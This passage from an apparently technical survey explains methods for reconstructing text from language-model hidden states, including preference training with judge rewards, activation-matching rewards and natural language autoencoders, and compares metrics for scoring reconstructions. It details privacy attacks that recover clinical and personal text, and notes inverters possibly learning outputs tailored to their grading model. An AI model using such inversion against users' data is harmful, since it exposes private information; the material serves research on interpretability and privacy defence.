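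Rep2Text did better on token F1, with 0.42 and 0.39. On ROUGE-1, which also counts shared words, it beat the uncorrected Vec2Text network by 0.03 for Mistral but trailed it by 0.01 for Llama. Vec2Text used T5-base, while Rep2Text used a Qwen decoder with 14 billion parameters, about 60 times as many. The much larger decoder therefore improved the results surprisingly little on familiar kinds of text.

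### Adapters with learned queries

In Rep2Text's adapter, $W_2$ needs a separate block of weights for every pseudo-token, so longer texts require a much larger adapter. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), by most of the same researchers, describes a similar adapter that reached a billion parameters at 128 pseudo-tokens. The paper favors an alternative based on the Q-Former, another design first used to connect images to language models. Zhao and colleagues use this design for reconstruction in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*.

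The query-based adapter first converts the hidden state into eight vectors called context slots, using one matrix multiplication and a normalisation. It also has 64 learnable queries. These are vectors that training adjusts but that start out the same for every hidden state. Each query then reads from the slots by cross-attention. For query $q_i$, and leaving out the normalisation and the division into several attention heads, the step is

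$$
\tilde{q}_i = q_i + W_o \sum_{j=1}^{8} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_q q_i) \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{8} \exp\big((W_q q_i) \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m}\big)}
$$

Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are two learned transformations of slot $j$, and $m$ is the length of $k_j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 and determine how much each slot contributes to query $i$. A small feed-forward network then processes each query separately. After a second round of both steps, the 64 queries serve as the pseudo-tokens.

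Under the formula, a single slot would always have a weight of 1, so every query would receive the same addition. The adapter therefore splits the vector into eight slots, which lets different queries receive different mixtures of them.

An additional pseudo-token now requires only one more query, which is a few thousand numbers. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the chosen query-based adapter had 241 million parameters, against 860 million for the best two-layer adapter, with LoRA matrices of equal size in the decoder. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The query-based adapter had a slightly lower token F1 (0.284 against 0.296) but a slightly higher BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning (0.369 against 0.353). Both scores are for answers to questions about a text, so they are weak evidence of which adapter would reconstruct the text better.

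*Faithful Activation Verbalization* also uses a different training recipe from Rep2Text. Zhao and colleagues train the adapter and the decoder's LoRA matrices together from the start, on about 166,000 texts that include news, tweets, scientific prose and requests to chatbots. The texts vary in length up to 64 tokens, but the adapter always produces 64 pseudo-tokens, so the decoder can no longer infer a text's length from their number and has to learn where to stop. The inverter then undergoes preference training, learning from comparisons between whole reconstructions.

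### Sampling many inputs instead of one

A single reconstruction doesn't show why the shipwreck list came back with the wrong date. The inverter may have misread the hidden state, or the states for "September 1842" and "January 1840" may be almost the same. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) use a similar network to investigate this kind of question. They use its decoder to generate many different inputs for one activation, then look for what the inputs have in common.

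They define the content of an activation $z$ through the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation:

$$
B = \{\, x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\}
$$

The function $f$ runs the target model on an input and returns the activation at the chosen place, $D$ measures distance, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold, usually 0.1. If the inputs in the set all have John as their subject and share nothing else, the activation encodes that the subject is John.

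There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose likely ones. The decoder is usually a two-layer transformer that receives the activation through the attention heads of each layer. It is trained in the standard way, with the original input as the target. To get varied proposals from the trained decoder, they raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, and sometimes add random noise to the activation. They then run each proposed input through the target model and measure how close its activation is to the given one. This check is the main practical difference from Rep2Text, where it can be hard to tell a faithful reconstruction from fluent but invented text.

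They also studied a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, using the output of one attention head for the sum 550 + 737. Inputs such as 539 + 709 produced practically the same activation, at a distance of 0.000, so the last two digits of each number have practically no effect on the head's output. Swapping the leading digits, as in 710 + 571, moved the activation by only 0.009, while replacing the 7 with a 6, as in 570 + 691, moved it by 0.073. The head therefore encodes the two hundreds digits but very little about their order. Researchers must choose how close two activations have to be to count as the same, but here a looser threshold gives a coarser description that is still consistent with the stricter one.

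This kind of reading also showed that the model didn't reliably account for a carry from the ones column when it computed the first digit of an answer. According to Huang and colleagues, this fault explains every mistake the model made.

The head examined in GPT-2 Small was one that earlier research had linked to copying names. The test sentences were like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For one activation, the sampled sentences differed in many ways, but Justin was the recipient in all those within the threshold.

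The distance check guarantees that each accepted input belongs in the set, but it can't reveal inputs that the decoder never proposes. If the decoder missed every sentence about Mary, a reader might wrongly conclude that the activation is specific to Justin. To test for gaps, Huang and colleagues listed all the possible inputs in one case study, and elsewhere they constructed counterexamples by hand, none of which fell inside the set.

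Their largest target was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to models of up to 14 billion parameters. It feeds the activation into the decoder through dedicated control layers instead of placing it before the text as extra tokens, which makes sampling considerably more efficient.

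## Training an inverter with rewards

Most of the inverters described so far were trained with cross-entropy loss, which compares their predictions with the source text one token at a time. This makes training efficient, but it never measures the quality of a finished reconstruction.

Cross-entropy gives every token in a passage equal weight. One test passage in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* is about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as host. An inverter that assigns a probability of 10% to the correct token gets the same penalty whether that token is part of the date or a comma. Names and numbers tend to make up more of the total loss because they are harder to predict, but the objective doesn't account for how important they are to a reader.

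Teacher forcing adds to the problem. Suppose the hidden state reveals an awards ceremony in the early 2000s, but not the exact year. The inverter minimises cross-entropy by dividing the probability among several years, which is a sensible way to express doubt. When it generates text, however, it has to choose one year, and a wrong choice looks as certain as a right one. The inverter never makes this choice during training, so it never learns from a bad one.

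### From eight attempts to a preference

Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second phase of training that works on whole reconstructions. Their method, AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), starts with the supervised inverter from the previous section, which reads one last-token state through 64 pseudo-tokens. For each training text, this inverter writes eight reconstructions, choosing tokens randomly enough that the reconstructions differ.

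Each reconstruction then receives a reward:

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

The gist score $G$ and the detail score $D$ depend on two questions about the source text, one about its overall meaning and one usually about a specific fact. For the awards passage, the detail question is about the event's number in its series. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answers both questions from the reconstruction alone. The same model then compares each answer with the source text and gives it a grade, which AVPO converts to a scale from 0 to 1. $A$ is anchor F1, the overlap in proper nouns and numbers. If the source contains neither, gist and detail count equally.

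Suppose one attempt scores 0.75 for gist, 1 for detail and 0.4 for anchors, so its reward is 0.73. Another conveys the subject equally well but has the wrong number in the series and fewer correct names. It scores 0.75, 0 and 0.2, so its reward is 0.32.

Error signals from these rewards cannot pass back through sampled words, so AVPO uses the rewards only to choose a pair of attempts to compare. The preferred text $z^+$ is the attempt with the highest reward, excluding any in which at least half of the four-token sequences are repeats. The rejected text $z^-$ is the one with the lowest reward of all eight. AVPO keeps the pair only if the rewards differ by more than 0.2 and the preferred text has at least as high an anchor F1 as the rejected one.

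The inverter learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers also use to train chatbots on human preferences. With $h$ for the hidden state, the loss for one pair is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right)
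$$

Here $\pi(z \mid h)$ is the probability that the inverter assigns to the whole text $z$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the inverter made before this phase. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the inverter close to the frozen copy. At the start, the two inverters are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It can therefore fall even if the preferred text becomes less likely, as long as the rejected text's probability falls by a larger factor.

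AVPO then repeats the process for up to six rounds. In each round, the latest inverter writes eight new attempts per text and serves as the new frozen reference. Writing and grading the attempts typically took about 10 GPU-hours per run, compared with about two for the DPO updates.

### Reading first, answering later

Zhao and colleagues test the finished inverter in the same way, by having a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction alone.

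The main competing methods use one model both to read activations and to answer questions about them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), LatentQA fine-tunes a language model on examples that each contain an activation, a question and the correct answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains LatentQA-style readers on more varied tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) first trains its adapter on reconstruction, then trains the adapter and decoder to answer questions.

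When one of these readers gives a wrong date, it is hard to tell whether it failed to read the date or failed to answer the question. AVPO produces a text that anyone can check. If the date is in the text, the answering model made the mistake. If it isn't, the error came from the inverter or the hidden state.

Correct answers are also hard to interpret, because the reader may only have recovered the source text and answered from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already shown that this is possible, in the version of their paper now titled *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They gave reconstructions from their per-token inverter to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it six kinds of factual question. Llama averaged 64% correct, the same as a LatentQA reader with direct access to the hidden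 states.

Some of those questions, such as which currency a country uses, also required knowledge that the source text didn't contain. So a separate answering model can still fill gaps from its own knowledge, but the reconstruction shows what information it was given.

### The gains and their source

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues retrained the three readers on their own texts and gave each a single last-token state from Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score is the average of the gist and detail scores on 1,560 test texts.

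| Method | Decoder | Overall score | Repetitive outputs | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | – | – |
| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.475 | – | – |
| UAV | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.492 | – | – |
| AVPO, supervised only | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 |
| AVPO, one round | Qwen3-4B | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 |
| AVPO, four rounds | Qwen3-4B | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 |

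The supervised inverter scored below all three readers before training with rewards and well above them afterward, with a decoder half the size of theirs. Its gist score rose from 0.346 to 0.625 and its detail score from 0.433 to 0.623. With hidden states from Mistral-Small-24B, the same decoder went from 0.411 to 0.638, while the best reader scored 0.516.

This is strong evidence that supervised training had not taught the inverter to extract all the usable information in the hidden state. It is weaker evidence that reconstructing before answering is the better design, because AVPO had up to six rounds of feedback from the model that graded the test, and the question-answering readers had none. A fairer comparison would give a reader the same preference training.

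To see what each part of the reward contributes, Zhao and colleagues trained separate inverters for one round on hidden states from Qwen3-4B, with a second copy of Qwen3-4B as the decoder:

| Training | Gist | Detail | Anchor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist reward | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail reward | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Anchor reward | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
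| Gist and detail | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.211 |
| Full reward | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |
| Preferred texts only, no DPO | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 |

Surprisingly, the gist reward produced a higher detail score than the detail reward, possibly because a detail question usually tests a single fact and gives little information about the rest of the reconstruction. Small differences in the table may also be noise. When the researchers repeated the full-reward experiment with five random seeds, the gain in gist averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

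The full reward isn't the best on any measure. Zhao and colleagues chose it as a compromise, because the gist and detail rewards alone made names and numbers less accurate.

The last row is a control that tests whether training on better examples is enough to improve the inverter. This inverter was trained on only the preferred texts, with ordinary cross-entropy, and barely improved on gist or detail. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from the comparison with worse attempts. This makes sense, because the inverter could already write the preferred texts, and imitating them gives it little information about what to avoid.

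### Is the higher score real?

Qwen3-32B answers the questions and grades the answers in both training and testing. The test texts are new, but the inverter has had several rounds to learn what this particular model responds to. Zhao and colleagues checked the judge by having other models grade 2,000 of the same answers. Qwen3-32B's grades had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with those of both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, so its grading isn't unusual. But because this check only regrades existing answers, it can't show whether the inverter has learned to write reconstructions that work especially well when Qwen3-32B is the model answering from them.

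The reconstructions did become worse as texts. After four rounds of training on Llama-3.1-8B states, more than a third of the Qwen3-4B inverter's outputs were repetitive. When Mistral-Small-24B decoded its own states, 56% were. One reconstruction of a patient summary contains the phrase "symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of". AVPO never chooses a heavily repetitive attempt as the preferred text, but it can choose one just under the limit, which may be how the repetition spreads.

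Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable if the output preserves the information, but repetitive outputs don't always do so. On Wikipedia passages, one round of DPO lowered the detail score of the inverter that used Llama as its decoder, and repetitive outputs accounted for about 70% of the drop.

The reconstructions also grew longer, from an average of 29 words with the supervised inverter to 48 after four rounds of training with rewards. The supervised inverter learned to stop where the source stops, so its average is probably close to the length of a typical source. The gist and detail rewards have no penalty for length, and a longer text gives the answering model more chances to find something useful. Extra names do lower anchor F1, which made up 30% of the reward, but with the Qwen3-4B decoder this score still fell gradually from round to round.

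BERTScore, the measure of similarity in meaning mentioned earlier, also fell, from 0.424 for the supervised inverter in the ablation to 0.348 after training on the gist reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that BERTScore is a poor guide to whether a reconstruction preserves information. They may be right, since it also proved useless as a reward. But BERTScore is one of the few measures here that don't involve Qwen3-32B, and it could also have fallen because the inverter learned to produce text that Qwen3-32B scores highly, rather than text that preserves more information.

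The best evidence that the gain is real comes from a test on 250 harmful requests, a kind of text the inverter had not been trained to reconstruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. With Llama as both target and decoder, AVPO's score for identifying the request's intent rose from 0.64 to 0.77. UAV, the best of the other readers, scored 0.66. The answering model scored 0.07 when it received no text, so guessing explains little of the result. Qwen3-32B still answered the questions, so the test replaced it only as judge.

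One of these requests is about whether to start taking a cure-all herb promoted by an unaccredited practitioner online. The supervised inverter turned this into a question about "a new supplement called NeuroBoost", a product it had invented. After DPO, the reconstruction was a question about whether to trust a new health product. This is vaguer but closer to the original request, and the intent score rose from 0 to 0.75.

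The gains don't extend to every kind of information. AVPO was already good at naming the category of harm before DPO, and its score rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. On clinical summaries, DPO improved recovery of the main complaint but made the patient's age and sex less accurate. AVPO has probably made inverters better at conveying what a text is about. The main evidence that it improves recovery of exact facts is the detail score, which comes from the same model that supplied the rewards.

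### Rewards measured in activations

Another way to score a reconstruction is to run it through the target model and compare the resulting hidden state with the original. The two should be close if the text is right, so no judge of the wording is needed. InversionView used this check to filter finished samples, and it can also serve as a reward during training.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a text generator in this way. Its input is a vector $v$, which may be a hidden state or some other direction of interest, and it writes a text $x$. The target model then processes $x$, and the score is the best match between $v$ and the hidden state at any position:

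$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

The generator starts as a copy of the target model, Qwen3.6-27B. Supervised training on eight million pairs of vectors and texts teaches it to write from a vector. Reinforcement learning then runs for 300 steps. At each step the generator writes eight texts for each of 2,048 vectors, and the update makes texts with above-average scores more likely. The reward uses only the last 16 tokens of each text and includes a small penalty for length.

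On 486 hidden states from unseen web text, one generated text per state reached an average cosine of 0.76, with the mean activation subtracted from both vectors. The best match in 10 million tokens of existing text averaged 0.57. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't compare supervised and reinforcement learning with equal compute, so it isn't clear how much of this accuracy comes from the reward.

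This reward does not compare the output with the source text. For a sentence about a cart whose wheel pulls to the left, the generator wrote about a woman in a "grocery store" who "let the cart drift", though the source never mentions a store. An interpretability researcher would welcome this output because it makes explicit something the model had inferred, but it is a failure for an attacker who wants the original words. According to the injectivity theorem, only the source text should reproduce the hidden state exactly, but many other texts could reach a cosine of 0.76.

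Working without a source text also has advantages. The generator can train on directions that no single text produced, and anyone with the target model can check its output. But De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that the generator could learn to write degenerate text that happens to match. Its outputs for a given direction were less varied than matching passages from real text. They also tested it on 512 features, which are directions that a separate network had identified as possible units of meaning. The generator failed to activate 6.5% of these features in 64 attempts each.

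AVPO's preference training can also work with this kind of reward. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to train a model that explains such features in words. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate explanation, and the explanation whose texts activate the feature most strongly is preferred. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, texts written from the final explanations activated the right feature 58% of the time, compared with 34% for texts written from the kind of explanations the explainer first learned from.

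Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also use a reward based on activations, but a second trained network takes the place of the target model. In the design of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one network describes a hidden state $h$ in a text $z$, and another, the reconstructor $\mathrm{AR}$, turns the text back into a vector. The reward for the description is

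$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Both networks train together, and nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train the describer on ordinary summaries, then penalise it for departing from their style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found false details in the descriptions. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. A description with such errors can still be distinctive enough to identify its activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple classifiers extracted more information from the same activations.

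In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps of this training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a book excerpt was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reward kept rising. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding the vector were replacing details useful to a reader. In the extreme case, the description would repeat the source text, which they regard as a degenerate solution, though it would be a perfect one for a text inverter. A version that read 12 consecutive hidden states came closer to this, copying an average of 11 tokens in a row from the source, compared with about three for the standard version.

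They also tried adding a reward from a judge that checked the descriptions for false claims. Using the judge throughout training reduced errors, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. The standard version placed a Cornell event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained with the judge mentioned only a "likely university setting". Using the judge for only the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

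## Scoring a reconstruction

The usual measures can lead to completely different judgments of the same reconstruction. In a Rep2Text example short enough to score by hand, the source is "List of shipwrecks in September 1842 The list of ship", and the inverter produced "List of shipwrecks in January 1840 The list of ship". Zhao and colleagues published seven of the scores below. The scores for exact match, token F1, BLEU and anchor F1 follow from their definitions, with each word as a token and capitalization ignored.

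| Measure | What it compares | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole text | 0 |
| Token F1 | Distinct words | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-1 | Words, including repeats | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | Words in the same order | 0.80 |
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors that depend on context | 0.99 |
| Structure (judge model) | Grammatical pattern | 0.8 |
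| Entity (judge model) | Names and key objects | 0.8 |
| Topic (judge model) | Subject matter | 1.0 |
| Anchor F1 | Proper nouns and numbers | 0 |

### Counting shared words

Exact match is the share of texts reconstructed without an error, but researchers differ on what counts as an error. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitals and stray whitespace. The Llama inverter returned the Pizza Hut Park fragment with one wrong capital, which would be an exact match by their rule but a failure under a strict comparison.

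Exact match counts a near miss as a failure, so it is very sensitive to small differences in accuracy on long texts. Dong and colleagues ran a search-based attack on long coding prompts to two Qwen models. Token F1 was 98.9 for one model and 99.8 for the other, but exact match was 13% for the first and 64% for the second.

Token F1 combines precision, the share of output tokens that occur in the source, with recall, the share of source tokens that occur in the output. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) follows Morris and colleagues in comparing sets of tokens, so a repeated word counts once. The two shipwreck texts have eight distinct words each and share six, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

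ROUGE also counts repeats. For runs of $k$ words, called $k$-grams,

$$
P_k = \frac{\text{shared } k\text{-grams}}{k\text{-grams in output}}, \qquad
R_k = \frac{\text{shared } k\text{-grams}}{k\text{-grams in source}}, \qquad
\text{ROUGE-}k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}
$$

Eight of the ten words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.8. Each text has nine pairs of adjacent words. The wrong date changes three of them ("in September", "September 1842" and "1842 The"), so six match and ROUGE-2 is 0.67. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence has eight words, so ROUGE-L is also 0.8.

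Token F1 and ROUGE-1 ignore word order. If an inverter reconstructs "Alice likes Bob" as "Bob likes Alice", both measures give a perfect score, while ROUGE-2 gives 0 and ROUGE-L gives 0.33.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses only precision. With $p_n$ for the share of the output's $n$-word runs that occur in the source,

$$
\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}
$$

The factor $b$ lowers the score if the output is shorter than the source, and is 1 otherwise. For the shipwreck list, the four precisions are 0.8, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.29, and BLEU is 0.53. A single wrong word can break four different runs of four words, so scattered errors lower BLEU much more than they lower token F1. The score also depends on how researchers average it across texts. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) computes BLEU for each text separately, while Elaasar and Lopes first pool the counts from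 all texts, which gives longer texts more weight.

All these scores depend on how the scorer divides the text. Dong and colleagues compute token F1 with Llama-3's tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. It would split 1842 into "184" and "2", and 1840 into "184" and "0", so the wrong year would get half credit. Unusual surnames are also split into pieces, so a wrong surname can get partial credit for the pieces it shares with the right one. A token F1 of 80 under one tokenizer may therefore not be comparable to 80 under another, or to 80 computed on whole words.

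Like ROUGE-1, the other word-counting measures give all words equal weight. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes token F1 as a measure of keyword recovery, which overstates what it measures. In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the generative attack of Li, Xu and Song and compared it with an older method that predicts an unordered set of words. On Wikipedia sentences, with one embedding model, the two had almost the same token F1, 36.4 for the generative attack and 37.5 for the older method. But the generative attack recovered 15.2% of the named entities, and the older method only 2.5%.

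### Similarity scores don't start at zero

Counting matching words can give a good paraphrase a low score, so many researchers also measure similarity in meaning. The simplest way is to turn each text into one vector with an embedding model and take the cosine between the two vectors. Dong and colleagues do this with an open model called bge-large-en-v1.5 and report the result on a scale to 100.

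One baseline attack they tested produced unreadable text that shared no tokens with the source. Its token F1, BLEU and exact match were all zero, but its cosine similarity was 44. Readable text on the right general subject would probably score higher than that, even if it recovered nothing else about the source. When they used their T5 inverter on coding prompts to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, one version reached a similarity of 75 with a token F1 of 29 and a BLEU of 4. Any two programming exercises have a lot in common, so much of that 75 may reflect only that the output was also a programming exercise. To check this, researchers could score each reconstruction against a different source from the same collection and report the average alongside the main result.

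Some researchers compute cosine similarity with the same embedding model they are attacking, as in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. This creates a further problem for methods such as Vec2Text, which uses that similarity to guide its corrections. A high score then shows that the search raised the similarity, and researchers need a different measure to check whether the text is correct.

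BERTScore compares texts word by word. A language model computes a vector for each token in its context, and each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text. For source vectors $u_i$ and output vectors $v_j$, recall is

$$
R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j)
$$

Recall matches each token in the original text to the token in the output with the most similar vector, then averages the similarities. Precision does the same starting from the output, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In a title about shipwrecks, "September" and "January" play the same role and have very similar vectors, so a reconstruction with the wrong date can score 0.99.

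Unadjusted BERTScores also bunch together near the top of the scale. In Elaasar and Lopes's results, every kind of prose scored above 87 out of 100 with every embedding model, while exact match ranged from 8% to 47%. They used a model called RoBERTa-large, for which unrelated English sentences average about 83. A common correction rescales the scores so that this average becomes zero:

$$
B' = \frac{B - B_0}{1 - B_0}
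$$

With $B_0 = 0.83$, Elaasar and Lopes's lowest prose score falls from 0.87 to about 0.26, and their highest from 0.98 to about 0.88. Zhao and colleagues apply this correction in their AVPO experiments and use a different language model, so the BERTScore of 0.42 for their supervised inverter can't be compared with Elaasar and Lopes's figures.

### Judge models

A judge model can follow written instructions about which errors matter. For Rep2Text, GPT-4.1-mini compared each reconstruction with its source and gave three scores from 0 to 5, which Zhao and colleagues divided by 5. The structure score measures grammar and sentence pattern, and its instructions allow a 4 when only the entities have changed. The topic score measures whether the reconstruction stays on the same subject and, like the structure score, is not meant to detect a wrong date.

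The entity score should detect a changed name, because its instructions reserve full marks for outputs that keep all the key entities. But the judge gave full marks to a reconstruction that changed the singer "Rob James" to "Mark Jones", and to another that changed "Tyler, the Creator production discography" to "Metro Boomin production discography". It seems to have rewarded the right kind of entity even when the name was wrong. Rep2Text's average entity score of 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't mean that the inverter recovered 74% of names.

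Zhao and colleagues checked the judge against one graduate student, who rated reconstructions of invented clinical notes under the same instructions. On average, the student gave higher marks than the judge for structure (0.23 against 0.12), almost the same for entities (0.29 against 0.28) and much lower marks for topic (0.36 against 0.57). Zhao and colleagues consider these differences reasonable, but the gap on topic is large, and topic is the measure on which Rep2Text does best, averaging 0.91 on Wikipedia passages. Nobody compared the judge with a person on those passages. The similar averages for entities also don't show that the student and the judge agreed about individual texts.

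For AVPO's gist and detail scores, the judge marks answers to questions instead of the reconstruction. The answering model must always give its best guess, which the judge scores from 0 to 4. The judge's instructions are much stricter than Rep2Text's because a wrong name or date scores 0 even if it is of the right type. For example, if the question were which month the shipwreck list covers, the wrong answer "January" would score 0.

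These scores cover only what the two questions ask about, and their practical range varies by question. When the task was to name the category of a harmful request, answers scored 0.26 with no text and 0.85 with the original request, so AVPO's 0.78 is close to the practical maximum.

Qwen3-32B's close agreement with other judge models doesn't rule out errors that they all share, because that comparison included no human ratings.

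### Checking names and numbers

Anchor F1 avoids judges. A standard language-processing tool picks out the proper nouns and numbers in each text, and the score is

$$
\text{anchor F1} = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat{A}|}{|A| + |\hat{A}|}
$$

where $A$ is the set from the source and $\hat{A}$ the set from the reconstruction. If the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the output contains Alice and London, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. For the shipwreck list, the sets are September and 1842 against January and 1840. They share nothing, so the score is 0.

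The matching is literal, so "54" doesn't match "fifty-four" and a nickname doesn't match a full name. The measure also ignores how names relate to each other, so "Bob likes Alice" again gets full marks as a reconstruction of "Alice likes Bob". It ignores all information in ordinary words too, such as a symptom or a diagnosis. The average excludes texts without anchors.

Other measures start from a list of what is sensitive. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) measures the share of sensitive tokens that appear in the reconstruction. This measures only recall, so an inverter could raise its score by adding plausible names to every output. In AVPO's clinical test, the UAV reader named the patient correctly in 8% of cases and invented a name in 87%. After four rounds of preference training, AVPO named the patient correctly in 3% of cases and invented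 a name in 10%. Recall alone would rank UAV higher, although an attacker would have little reason to believe any name UAV produced.

Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, reconstructed hospital texts from gradients, the updates that a model sends during shared training, and measured how many medical terms they recovered with different tokenizers. On discharge summaries, a general tokenizer and a radiology tokenizer both gave exact matches for about 42% of sentences at the smallest batch size. Yet the reconstructions contained 12.5% of 1,440 listed medical terms with the general tokenizer and 18.1% with the radiology one. A term counted if it appeared anywhere in the reconstructed summaries, so the measure doesn't show that the attacker linked it to the right patient.

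### Averages and degenerate output

Attacks with similar average scores can make very different errors. Dong and colleagues tried two search methods on the same short prompts, using hidden states from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. The first had a token F1 of 87.9 and recovered 6% of prompts exactly. The second had a lower F1, 82.6, but recovered 48% exactly. Every exact match has an F1 of 100, so the remaining prompts average about 87 for the first method and 66 for the second. The first makes small errors in almost every prompt, while the second recovers about half of them exactly and does much worse on the rest. The second method scores higher on BLEU and exact match, and the first scores higher on token F1 and cosine similarity. Publishing the distribution of scores would show this difference.

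Repetition needs its own test because some measures can't detect it. If token F1 compares sets, writing "symptoms" five times costs no more than writing it once. Zhao and colleagues therefore look at the runs of four tokens in each output. With $M$ runs, of which $U$ are distinct, the repetition rate is

$$
1 - \frac{U}{M}
$$

They flag an output if this value is at least 0.5 and $M$ is at least 8. Outputs of ten tokens or fewer can never be flagged but still count toward the total, so a collection of short texts can make repetition look rarer than it is.

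A second test measures how often different inputs produce identical outputs, which would suggest that the inverter is ignoring the hidden state. In AVPO's main comparison, this rate never exceeded 0.4%, even when more than half of the outputs were repetitive. This rules out an inverter that repeats one output for every input, but one that changed a single word of the same generic sentence each time would still pass. A stricter test would check whether each reconstruction can be matched to its own source among many others.

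### Choosing a measure

For privacy, the right measure depends on what the attacker wants. If the wording itself is secret, exact match and BLEU are suitable, and Parampottupadam and colleagues leave out BERTScore because a paraphrase isn't literal leakage. But a paraphrase can still do harm. One of AVPO's clinical examples concerns a Ms. Montgomery, aged 44, with irregular periods and hot flashes. The supervised inverter described "a 45 year old female" with the same two complaints. It had the wrong age and no name, so its anchor F1 would be 0. But a server operator who already knows whose phone sent the hidden state doesn't need the name, and would still learn her symptoms. The best measure of harm would count how many of the sensitive facts the reconstruction gets right and how many false ones it adds. The worst cases matter as well as the average, because harm falls on individuals.

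Estimating how much information a hidden state contains is harder, because every score also depends on the inverter. Strict question-answering scores are probably the most useful for this, since a paraphrase can still score well but a wrong date lowers the score. They still need to be compared with the scores that the decoder and answering model get without the hidden state.

When an inverter's output serves as an explanation, readers must be able to understand it and rely on its claims. Gist scores measure part of this, but researchers should report them with the rates of invented details and repetition. InversionView's check for a similar activation can't replace these measures, because a text can match the activation well and still contain details that weren't in the source, such as the invented grocery store.

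## Separating what the hidden state holds from what the decoder guesses

A trained inverter draws on the hidden state and on what its decoder already knows about language and the world, and a reconstruction doesn't show which words came from which. Bayes' rule separates the two. Dong and colleagues used it to explain why unfamiliar prompts are harder to recover, but it applies to every reconstruction. For a text $x$ and observed hidden states $h$,

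$$p(x \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid x)\; p(x)}{p(h)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate text, so only the numerator affects which one is most probable. The prior, $p(x)$, is the text's probability before considering the hidden states. It is high for a stock phrase and very low for any particular phone number. The likelihood, $p(h \mid x)$, measures how well a candidate text accounts for the hidden states.

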